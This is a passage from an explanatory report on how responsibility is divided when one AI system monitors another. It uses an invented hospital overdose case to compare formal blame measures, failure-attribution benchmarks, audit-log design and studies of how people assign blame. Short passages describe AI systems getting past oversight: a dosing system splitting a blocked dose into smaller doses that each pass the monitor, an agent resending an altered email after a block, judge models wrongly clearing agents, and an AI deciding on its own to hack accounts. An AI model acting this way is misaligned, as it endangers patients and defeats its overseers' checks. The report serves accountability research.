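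The first monitor's score is less clear. It is 1 if the investigator may suppose that the second monitor would have let through a dose it was built to block, and 1/2 if not. Suzy's score depends on a similar assumption. She scores 1 if the investigator may imagine that Billy threw and missed. If that is too far-fetched because Billy never misses, the investigator has to imagine that he did not throw, which counts as a change, and Suzy scores 1/2.

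The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose adding weights so that the first gets more. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their definition both people score 1, and their weights leave both at 1. In the invented hospital, a monitor that barely missed its threshold would likewise score as high as one that found nothing suspicious.

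Despite these problems, the degree may match, at least qualitatively, the way people allocate responsibility, as Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*.

### Degrees of blame

To calculate a degree of responsibility, an investigator must know all the relevant facts, but the parties did not know them all when they acted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame. They calculate a party's degree of responsibility in each situation it considered possible before acting, then average the results, giving more weight to more probable situations.

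Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

For the hypothetical hospital, the relevant act is the decision to rely on one dosing system and one monitor. Suppose a pharmacist would otherwise have prepared the right dose. The decision then has a degree of responsibility of 1 whenever both systems fail and 0 whenever they don't, so the hospital's degree of blame for an overdose is the probability that both fail. With the failure rates used earlier, the result depends on what the hospital believed:

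| What the hospital believed about the two systems | Degree of blame for one overdose |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 1/20,000 |
| They are equally likely to be independent or to share a weakness | about 1/3,600 |
| They share a weakness | 1/2,000 |

If the hospital assumed independence but should have known about the shared weakness, its degree of blame is ten times what its own beliefs would suggest. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but a lawyer might argue that it is high because the danger was well documented and he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The lawyer has to persuade the court which set of beliefs to use, because the formula does not determine this.

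If both products are built on language models, the evidence of shared errors rules out the first row of the table. Choosing between the other two rows still means judging how much a careful hospital would have found out.

All three figures look much too small for a decision that injured somebody, partly because they concern one particular dose. Over 100,000 doses, the chance of at least one overdose is about 99.3 per cent even if the systems fail independently, so the hospital's degree of blame for "at least one overdose" is close to 1 whatever it believed. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps to identify who did what, but here a narrow description brings the hospital's degree of blame close to 0.

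The figures also depend on when the investigator calculates them. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. If a cold costs 300 dollars, the spraying costs the neighbour 30 dollars on average. Once the neighbour has caught a cold, there is a 1 in 3 chance that he would have avoided it without the insecticide, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributed to him is 100 dollars. In the hospital's case, once investigators establish that both systems failed, the degree of blame rises to 1.

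Tibebu and Shemtaga's limit on responsibility gave the wrong result in the gunman case because it was based only on his chances before he fired. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have used three standpoints: what a party believed beforehand, what it should have believed, and what it knew afterwards.

### The Shapley value

The degree of responsibility is also 1 both for a voter who decides an election alone, by 1 vote to 0, and for each of the hundred voters who win one by 100 to 99. Yet each of the hundred could reasonably say that 99 other people had done the same. When Chockler and Halpern wrote, Halpern was working on a definition that would separate the two cases by using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a total among the people who produced it together.

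The calculation for the invented hospital starts with every system doing its job. Each system's correct behavior is then replaced with what it really did, one system at a time, in random order. When the overdose first occurs, the system whose failure was just added bears the whole responsibility for that order. A system's Shapley value is its average share of responsibility over all possible orders, so the values always add up to 1.

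With one monitor, the dosing system and the monitor can fail in two orders, and harm occurs only once both have failed. The system that fails second bears the responsibility in that order. Each system is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. With two monitors that can each block the dose, harm requires all three systems to fail, so each gets 1/3.

In the majority vote, the four systems can fail in 24 different orders. The dosing system completes the overdose if it fails third or fourth, after at least two monitors have failed. This happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its share is 1/2. The three monitors split the other 12 orders equally, so each has a share of 1/6.

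*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) compares the two approaches. In one example, player 3 can bring about a result with either player 1 or player 2. All three have a degree of 1/2, based on the smallest successful group each belongs to, even though no group can succeed without player 3. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each. However, degrees can be compared across cases, while Shapley values only rank the parties within one case.

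This limitation arises because Shapley values depend on whom the investigator includes. If the hospital's choice of threshold counts as a separate necessary failure, the dosing system, the monitor and the hospital get 1/3 each. If the regulator could also have prevented the harm by refusing to approve the monitor, including it reduces each share to 1/4, so every party has an incentive to identify others at fault.

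Each party's share also depends on whether the investigator splits a product into parts. If the investigator counts the monitor as two systems, a detector and an alarm, both of which failed to do what was needed, the dosing system's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the monitor company's share rises to 2/3. A different description of the same equipment would then move a sixth of the bill from one company to the other.

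An exact calculation can also be impractical because it has to consider every possible group of parties. Four parties form 16 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 parties form more than a million. Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider methods of this type fair but think they require too much computation for large systems.

### When decisions follow one another

The calculations so far treat the overdose as a single event. In practice, the two systems make decisions all day, and earlier decisions affect later ones. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies programs that cooperate over many steps. It compares how well the programs perform on average with the best they could have achieved together, and divides the difference among them as blame.

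They show that no method of dividing it can always meet four conditions, each of which seems reasonable:

- The shares add up to the whole difference.
- Parties that contribute equally get equal shares.
- A party that makes no difference gets nothing.
- If a party does at least as well as before and the others change nothing, its blame does not rise.

Their proof needs only two parties, each making one choice. In the hospital example, suppose each company can supply a basic, middle or top version of its product. The table shows how much patients benefit from each combination.

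| | Basic dosing system | Middle dosing system | Top dosing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic monitor** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Middle monitor** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Top monitor** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Both companies supply the basic version, so patients get a benefit of 0 when they could have had 2. Either company could have closed this gap alone by supplying its top version, so each gets a blame of 1. If the monitor company switches to its middle version, the benefit rises to 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. But patients then get 0.9 whatever the dosing company supplies, so the dosing company gets no blame and the monitor company gets all 1.1. The monitor company's blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch helped patients.

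A regulator who based fines on such shares would give the monitor company a reason to keep selling the basic version, which is worse for patients. One could still defend the shares as fair, because the middle monitor made it impossible for the dosing company to close the gap.

Since no method can meet all four conditions, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several that each give something up. Besides the Shapley value, they include:

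- **Marginal contribution**, which is the amount by which a party could have improved the result alone.
- **The Banzhaf index**, which averages the difference a party would make when added to each possible group of others, counting every group equally.
- **Average participation**, their own method, which splits what each possible group could have saved equally among those of its members who can make a difference, and then averages over all groups.

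All four methods treat equal contributors equally and give nothing to a party that makes no difference. They still produce quite different results for the invented majority vote, if the harm counts as 1:

| Method | Dosing system | Each monitor | Total | Do shares always add up to the whole? | Can blame rise when a party improves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
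| Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | No | Yes |
| Marginal contribution | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | No | No |
| Average participation | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.80 | No | Only if the improvement changes which parties matter |

Depending on the method, the dosing system's share ranges from a quarter to the whole, although nobody disputes the facts. Under marginal contribution, all three monitors have a share of zero because none of them could have prevented the overdose alone, which is the same mistake as in the but-for test. Under the Banzhaf index, the shares add up to more than the total harm. Under average participation, they never exceed the total, but here they leave a fifth of the harm unassigned.

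Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulation that closely resembles layered control. One program steers an object across a grid where some squares carry a penalty, and it may mistake some of these for ordinary squares. A second program can override the first, but incurs a small penalty each time. It learns when to override by using a model of the first program, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy.

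If blame is to encourage good performance, the overriding program should get the least blame when its model of the other program is accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation met this condition, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. A company that sold the overriding program and paid damages according to Shapley shares could therefore pay less, at least in a case like this one, if the program's model were inaccurate.

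An investigator usually has to estimate how each program tends to behave. In experiments by Triantafyllou and colleagues, treating the best estimate as certain typically gave a program too much blame. Their method guarantees that this never happens by assuming, for each program, the most favourable behaviour consistent with the evidence. However, it assigns less blame in total, which weakens the incentive to do better.

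These methods concern average performance, so they suit an insurer reviewing a year's results better than a family asking about one night. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses questions like the family's by assigning responsibility for specific events in a sequence of decisions.

### Weights for a delegation chain

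When one system passes a task to another, one way to divide responsibility is by how much authority each system passed on. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes weights for doing this in chains of AI agents. Each handover has a delegation degree between 0 and 1. At 0, the receiving system only makes a recommendation, and at 1, it acts without review.

Suppose a ward-management program in the invented hospital passes a dosing task to the dosing system with a degree of 0.9. The dosing system passes the calculation to a specialised program for children's doses with a degree of 0.8. Under Sun's definition, a delegate's weight is the authority that reached it minus the part it passed on:

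- The dosing system gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18.
- The children's program gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

These weights sum to 0.9, although Sun states in a lemma that the weights always sum to 1. In general, they sum to the first delegation degree, because the later terms cancel. The missing 0.1 is the authority that the ward-management program, the first delegator, kept. The definition gives the first delegator no weight, and adding a weight of 1 − 0.9 for it would bring the sum to 1.

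The omission is awkward because the first delegator started the chain. Porter, who holds people responsible for choosing to delegate, would look first at that delegator or the people behind it. Sun's weights instead assign most of the responsibility to the last program in the chain, which cannot pay compensation or explain itself to the family. If the dosing system passed on all its authority, its weight would fall to 0, even if its designer knew that the children's program was unreliable.

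Sun also proves an upper limit on the largest weight in a chain, 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, where *a* is the highest delegation degree and *n* is the number of delegates. He presents it as a measure of how diffuse accountability becomes in long chains. The limit is correct, but it gives very little information about who is accountable, because it rises as the chain grows while the weights generally shrink. With ten delegates and a degree of 0.9 throughout, the last delegate has a weight of about 0.35 and each of the others has less than 0.1, but the limit is almost exactly 1.

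### Whose duty it was

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to include more of the moral question in the formula. They measure a party's causal contribution by how much less likely the harm would have been without its decisions. The party's share is proportional to this contribution, but only if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm. Institutions such as regulators bear the remaining responsibility if they had the authority and means to close the gap but did not.

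This protects a company from blame for something it could not have foreseen, but it does not determine each party's share. If the hypothetical dosing system and monitor contributed equally to a foreseeable overdose, the formula allows 0.5 each with nothing for the regulator, or 0.3 each with 0.4 for the regulator. In the majority vote, the formula assigns no share to three monitors from three different companies, because removing any one of them would not have changed the result. If one company had made all three, it would bear a share, because removing its decisions would have prevented the overdose. Hu and colleagues accept that people have to decide about foreseeability, authority and obligation, and want them to do so before a system goes into use.

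Obligation is the hardest factor to account for. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at a crossroads, both travelling below the speed limit. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision by driving differently. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the collision by speeding. A method that considers only outcomes gives more blame to the second driver. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own methods are of this type, so they want these methods to complement judgements based on rules and duties.

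Chockler and Halpern likewise leave out intentions and the alternatives a party had, though they consider both necessary for moral questions. The formulas still depend on some view of what each party should have done. To calculate the Shapley values, the investigator had to imagine every system doing its job, which required someone to decide whether the monitor's job was to catch every error or only 19 out of 20.

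Each party's share can depend on whom the investigator includes. For example, a pharmacist was asleep at home that night, but the patient would have been safe if he had come to the ward and checked the dose. He therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the investigator includes him with the dosing system and the monitor, he also has a Shapley value of 1/3.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition of causation that takes into account what is normal. This may exclude the pharmacist as a cause, since pharmacists normally sleep at night. But if he had been on duty and had slept through his shift, as everybody on that rota usually did, his sleep would have been just as normal and he would still have neglected his duty. The investigator therefore has to check the rota to see whether he was on duty.

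## Can investigators find out which system failed?

An investigator can check a rota in a minute, but to find out what the two systems in the hypothetical hospital did that night, they need the systems' logs, the records that programs write as they run. Dividing responsibility by a formula requires already knowing who did what, in which order and with what effect. Researchers have tested how well people and programs can work this out, mainly on groups of language models that split a task and exchange messages.

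### Finding the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 such groups. Over three rounds, three experts marked which program was at fault in each log and at which step. They chose the earliest decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the logs.

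Zhang and colleagues then had language models answer the same two questions. The best results were 53.5 per cent correct for the program and 14.2 per cent for the step, and accuracy fell as the logs got longer. *DCFA* (2026), a later paper on the same task, reports that newer methods also do worse on long logs. Naming the program is easier because a program may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right program, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. The step matters in the invented hospital because an investigator who knows that the monitor failed, but not when, cannot look up which threshold applied at the time.

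Failures are easier to trace when records show what each program received as well as what it produced. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such records for 220 failures from three systems. A language model that could search the records named the right program 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs, those figures fell to about 56 and 19 per cent. With the full records and the ability to re-run the system from a suspect step, the model found the right step 33.3 per cent of the time. In one of the three systems, the methods found only 8 per cent of the errors from the first third of a run, but 52 per cent of those from the last third. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

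*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces information backwards from the point where a failure becomes visible. It marks where an error entered, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. A language model then judges whether repairing a given step would have prevented the failure, but the method doesn't re-run the task to check that judgment. The method beat the previous best results for identifying the faulty step by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of the Who&When benchmark.

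An automated investigator can also be biased. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a language model that could run code and tests agreed with human reviewers about why an AI agent had failed almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. Weaker models too often attributed the failure to a defect in the task and gave plausible arguments that the agent was not at fault. A hospital that used a weaker model to investigate its dosing system might get a convincing explanation that wrongly clears the system.

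### Two rules and two culprits

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a labelling rule, and the rules differ on the case that matters in layered control, where one system makes an error and another fails to stop it. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive error. In the invented case that is the tenfold proposal, so by their rule the dosing system is at fault. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable and take each program's role into account. If one program invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they blame the checker. By their rule, the monitor is at fault.

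Both rules are reasonable for engineers who want to know what to repair first, but neither allows investigators to find that both systems failed. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, re-examined the Who&When logs and found that in 58.7 per cent of them a supervising program stayed silent through the decisive error but was not labelled as the one at fault. Some of these programs may have had no chance to notice the error, but the figure suggests that missed interventions are common in such logs and that the labels omit many of them.

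### What a log has to contain

*SARC*, a proposal by Besanson (2026) for building rules into AI agents, sets a useful standard. For every action, an auditor should be able to tell which rule applied, where the system checked it, what the result was and what happened next. Each rule should also have a declared source, such as a law or a contract, and a declared operating point, which for a monitor would be its threshold. The invented monitor would therefore need to log at least five things:

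| Entry | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The dose and patient data that the monitor received | Whether it judged the real patient or, say, an assumed weight of 70 kilograms |
| Its score and its verdict | Whether it overlooked the error or noticed something |
| The threshold at that moment | Whether another setting would have stopped the dose |
| Who set the threshold, and when | Whether the hospital chose it or left the supplier's default |
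| Whether an alarm reached a person, and what that person did | Whether the nurse had a chance to act |

Suppose the threshold was 0.75. If the tenfold dose scored 0.74, the investigator should ask whether the threshold was set too high. If it scored 0.05, the detector is more likely to be the problem, unless the monitor had received the wrong patient weight, in which case the problem is the connection between the systems. A log that shows only the current threshold would be misleading if a technician had lowered it the morning after the dose.

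These entries record what the monitor did, but not whether it was right. To tell whether it missed an error or intervened wrongly, a pharmacist has to work out the correct dose independently. The hospital therefore has to keep the blocked proposals too, even though they never reached a patient.

A complete log can still mislead investigators if it records compliance with bad rules. Besanson warns that if a rule overlooks some kind of harmful action, people can audit the system only against the wrong specification. If the hypothetical hospital had set maximum doses only for adults, its log would show no violations even when it overdosed a child.

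### Measuring a broken chain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a delegation chain that a log does not fully record. Agent A gives a task to agent B. B uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the system picked the add-on while it was running. An investigator using this log could identify B but could not trace the task back to A.

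They propose two measures for this. Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions for which the log preserves the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an investigator can recover, counting back from the last one. Suppose a ward-management program in the invented hospital passes ten tasks to the dosing system, which passes them to a program for children's doses. If the log links all three programs for six tasks and shows only the last program for the other four, completeness is 0.6 and average depth is 2.2 out of 3.

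Other measures concern the log's content. One is the share of relevant actions it records, and another is how many of the necessary details it includes for each one. A log that records every dose but never the amount could score perfectly on the first measure and close to zero on the second. Nian and colleagues also count how many rules an auditor can check using the log. If a rule requires a doctor's approval for large doses and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether anyone broke the rule.

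They also want the log to cover retries. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends an altered version after a human approves it. If the log contains only the final email, it looks ordinary. Likewise, the invented dosing system might respond to a block by proposing the same drug in several smaller doses, each of which passes. An investigator who saw only the small doses would blame the monitor's detector and never learn that the monitor had caught the overdose the first time.

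Good logging does not have to slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks an agent's actions before they happen and writes signed records, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But the tool mainly records who acted last, so it would not repair the broken chain. All their evidence comes from tools they built, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

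Du and Chen's method, Audita, tries to get from the record to a finding about each party. They designed it for groups of robots and AI programs, but it would work like this in the invented hospital:

1. Each system signs every message it sends, cites the messages it is acting on and states what effect the message should have. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that the companies, the hospital and the regulator can all detect later changes.
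2. After the overdose, the hospital defines the harm as a condition that the record can confirm, such as "the patient received more than the maximum dose". Audita collects every verified message that leads to it through citations.
3. Audita discards messages whose effects never arrived. If the monitor had blocked one tenfold proposal and passed a second, the first would drop out here.
4. It calculates each remaining party's degree of responsibility with a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula. An action that somebody should have taken counts as an event, so the dosing system's proposal and the monitor's failure to block it both score 1.
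5. It re-runs the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the harm becomes sufficiently less likely.
6. It compares what each party did with a list of duties that the parties registered beforehand, and reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as in the law of negligence.

The last step lets Audita report more than the name of a single culprit. A party may have broken a rule without affecting the outcome, or caused the harm while following every rule. If the register required the invented monitor to block all doses above the maximum, Audita would report it as culpable. If it only had to block doses that scored above the threshold, the monitor complied, and Audita would report it as involved but not culpable.

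### How well Audita performs

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models that solve school mathematics problems together. Three models each propose a solution, another combines the answers, and other models plan and verify. Of 145 failures, 138 were caused jointly by a model that got the answer wrong and the combining model, which would have prevented the failure if it had carried out its duty. The second test used simulated robot accidents based on patterns in 42 public accident reports.

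The table shows the responsibility error, which is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility that a method reports and the true ones.

| Method | Mathematics problems | Simulated robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita, full version | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.303 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers did slightly better on the mathematics problems, with an error of 0.159.

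The comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen define the true degrees with the same formula and the same kind of duties that Audita uses. Audita's error of zero on accidents they constructed mainly shows that the program calculates correctly. Shapley values are shares of a total, so they were bound to differ from the true degrees. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might do better.

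Du and Chen gave the judges 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, and the judges named a culprit every time, although the instructions offered "none" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because the party required to order a halt had not done so. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless Du and Chen listed the silent party among the candidates. The monitor in the invented hospital was also silent, so an investigator who relied on such a judge might never consider it.

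Audita's results depend on three assumptions:

- **Investigators can re-run the systems exactly.** This requires frozen versions of the models. If the invented companies host their models themselves and update them every month, a re-run gives only a statistical estimate, and none at all if the old version no longer exists. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, a reduced version of Audita named the right program in 40.8 per cent of cases, while judges using the same model managed 41.3 to 51.1 per cent.
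- **All influence passes through the recorded channel.** When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination elsewhere, Audita lost sight of 0.157 of the responsibility, though it blamed nobody wrongly. A phone call in which the supplier advised the invented hospital to raise its threshold would be invisible in the same way.
- **Nobody steals the signing keys.** Signatures are well worth having. In an unsigned copy of the record, forged entries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but in the signed record they changed nothing.

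The register of duties matters at least as much as these assumptions. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They also prove that if a system can follow its duties and still make mistakes, no check of conduct against duties can both clear every party that complied and catch every party whose wrong output caused harm. Audita clears those that complied, so if nobody had registered a duty to avoid tenfold errors, it would find no one culpable for the overdose. A company that helped write the register would therefore have a reason to keep its own duties few.

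### Whose evidence it is

A signature proves who wrote a log entry, but the entry can still be wrong. The hypothetical monitor's log shows the weight the monitor registered, which may differ from the weight on the chart, and it includes only what its designer chose to record. Because the log comes from the component under suspicion, the investigator should compare it with records that the monitor company does not control, such as those of the infusion pump that delivered the drug.

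The rest of the evidence is split among the dosing company, the monitor company and the hospital. Each may have to pay, so each has a reason to hand over only what helps its case. Nian and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record. They also point out that signing a log after the event cannot prove that nobody altered it before it was signed. Whether the family could force the companies to keep and disclose their records depends on the law.

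Even a perfect reconstruction may show only which component failed, not who is responsible. Suppose the investigator establishes that the monitor let the overdose through because its score was just below the threshold. That threshold could still be a typing error, an unreviewed default or a deliberate choice. The log might show whose account last changed it. To learn why that person changed it, what they knew and who had told them to, the investigator would have to interview people and read contracts, test reports and meeting minutes.

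## Whom do people blame when the supervising machine fails?

Jurors, newspaper readers and a patient's relatives usually judge who was at fault with much less information than investigators, who can spend months on logs and interviews. Psychologists study such judgments by asking participants to read vignettes, which are short invented stories, and rate how much each party is to blame. Experimenters can change one detail, such as whether a driver is a human or a machine, and see whether the ratings change.

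### When a machine monitors a machine

The study closest to layered control is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020). Its vignettes describe a car with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver monitors the first and has to intervene if it makes an error. Each can be a human or a machine, so there are four kinds of car. Two resemble real products: Tesla's Autopilot drives while a human monitors it, and Toyota's Guardian monitors a human driver. In a car with two machine drivers, one machine monitors the other.

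In the first of five studies, 786 U.S. residents each read about one kind of car and two accidents in which it killed a pedestrian. They rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The scores below combine both ratings.

In one accident, a missed intervention, the primary driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver did not swerve. Machines scored 68 when they filled both roles, 57.2 when driving with a human monitor, and 53.4 when monitoring a human driver. The car behaved the same way each time, so replacing one machine with a human lowered the other machine's score by about 11 to 15 points.

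In the other accident, a bad intervention, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian. The secondary driver scored about 64 points higher than the primary driver, and whether the secondary driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants blamed the two machines about equally after a missed intervention. If people judged the hypothetical hospital in the same way, they would blame the dosing system and the monitor about equally for the tenfold overdose, but would blame almost only the monitor for blocking the correct dose of an antibiotic. A monitor company that cared about its reputation would then have another reason to build a monitor that rarely intervenes.

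However, participants in the study rated the two machines as drivers of one car, not as products of different makers. In some later studies, participants rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car, but there was only one manufacturer, and none of those cars had two machine drivers. The family in the invented case would want to know which of two companies to blame, and how much to blame the hospital that combined their products.

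People don't seem to treat blame as a fixed total. Participants rated each driver separately, and the two machines' scores added up to 136, while a machine that drove alone in the second study scored 75.6. The two studies had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but adding a second machine seems to have only slightly reduced the blame on each. This fits better with Zimmerman's view that several people can each be fully responsible than with the idea that the shares must add up to 1.

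### Why the human gets more of the blame

In the first study, humans received blame scores about 17 points higher than machines for failing to intervene. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machines do not seem to explain the difference. Awad and Levine leave the reason open.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people see a machine as less free to choose than a human. They ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total. In each vignette, a bank employee handled loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague, and the team made a mistake. The story didn't indicate which of the two had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the employee.

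In the table, *d* is the difference between the two teams divided by the spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Whom participants judged, and for what | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, discrimination (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Somebody else, falsified financial information | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
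| Somebody else, a filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Themselves, loans that clients could not afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Somebody else, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Themselves, discrimination (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

(The paper gives two figures for the second row.)

The employee's share rose by 7 to 14 points in every comparison, for both serious and minor mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues stress that participants took on responsibility even when they were judging themselves. In the first study, though, participants still assigned themselves slightly less than half of it. They assigned more than half to a human colleague and a smaller share to the AI system.

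In the second study, participants also rated the employee as much more autonomous than the AI system. This difference statistically explains only 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the employee's share rose. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their first answer. The studies were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not published their analysis plan beforehand, and all four concerned bank loans. Still, the same result in four separate samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

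If autonomy matters, people should feel less responsible when a machine takes away their choices. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An automated support system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

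Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ from one another. The number of actions accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers, a large effect, according to a standard measure calculated from the published test result. Ratings of the drone's developer did not change with the number of actions. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI system either, but its results include a small effect, about 4 per cent of the variation.

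The drone experiment is a form of layered control, because one machine restricts the person who supervises another. If the monitor in the invented hospital offered the nurse a single button, she would rightly feel less responsible for the result. But the participants who had several actions felt responsible for a crash that none of those actions could have prevented. They judged their responsibility by the choice they seemed to have. A hospital could exploit this by giving its nurse two buttons that make no difference, which would put her in a moral crumple zone and make her feel that she deserved the blame. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices".

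### When one party instructs another

Some controlling systems give instructions, as a dispatch program does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied chains of instruction using a story about hacked bank accounts. In one version, a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking accounts. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI system decides to hack. Other versions swap the roles, so that the AI system gives the instruction and the human does the hacking. About 55 people read each original version and about 80 read each swapped one. The table shows how much they blamed each party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

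| Instruction and party | Human instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, human hacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Hack accounts": the one who instructs | 87 | 57 |
| "Hack accounts": the one who hacks | 47 | 87 |
| "Make money": the one who instructs | 50 | 26 |
| "Make money": the one who hacks | 74 | 94 |

When the instruction was to hack, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. When the instruction was only to make money, they blamed whoever decided to hack, but they rated a human who did so 20 points higher on blame than an AI system that did the same. The standardised differences in blame between the two parties within a story ranged from 0.48 (about medium) to 1.80 (very large).

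In a further study with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned and directed the hacking and a second program that carried it out step by step. When the user had asked only for money, the second program scored 79 for blame and the language model scored 70. When the user had ordered the hacking, both scored just under 50, with no significant difference between them.

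Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to one machine directing another, and the controlled system got somewhat more of the blame. The effect on the user was more striking. When the user asked only for money, the user's score was 50 with a single-machine AI system and 28 with a two-machine system, although the user did nothing different. If this carries over to hospitals, an operator could look less blameworthy just because its equipment consists of two machines instead of one. Shapley values also change when an investigator counts one product as two systems.

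Carro and Lagnado also conclude that dividing the AI system made it seem less of a cause, but the evidence for this is weak. Their figure for the divided system, 68.7, is the language model's score alone. The program that did the hacking scored 78.4, almost the same as the undivided system's 79.5.

In another study, they added the company that had developed the AI system. In one version, the company released the system after its tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the other, the company had not run the tests. Participants held the company highly responsible in both versions, to about the same degree. This would weaken the two companies' defense in the hypothetical case if they argued that they had never tested their products together. The two versions are hard to compare, however, because the user ordered a crime in the first and only left the system unsupervised in the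 second.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, so any fault that jurors want to assign to it has to go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined who receives that fault in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer", the company that offers the system to users. Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both accidents, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once.

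Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three participants had each first assigned 10 per cent of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Their second answers are examples of how participants handled the AI system's share after the explanation.

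| Victim | Deployer | User | What happened to the AI system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
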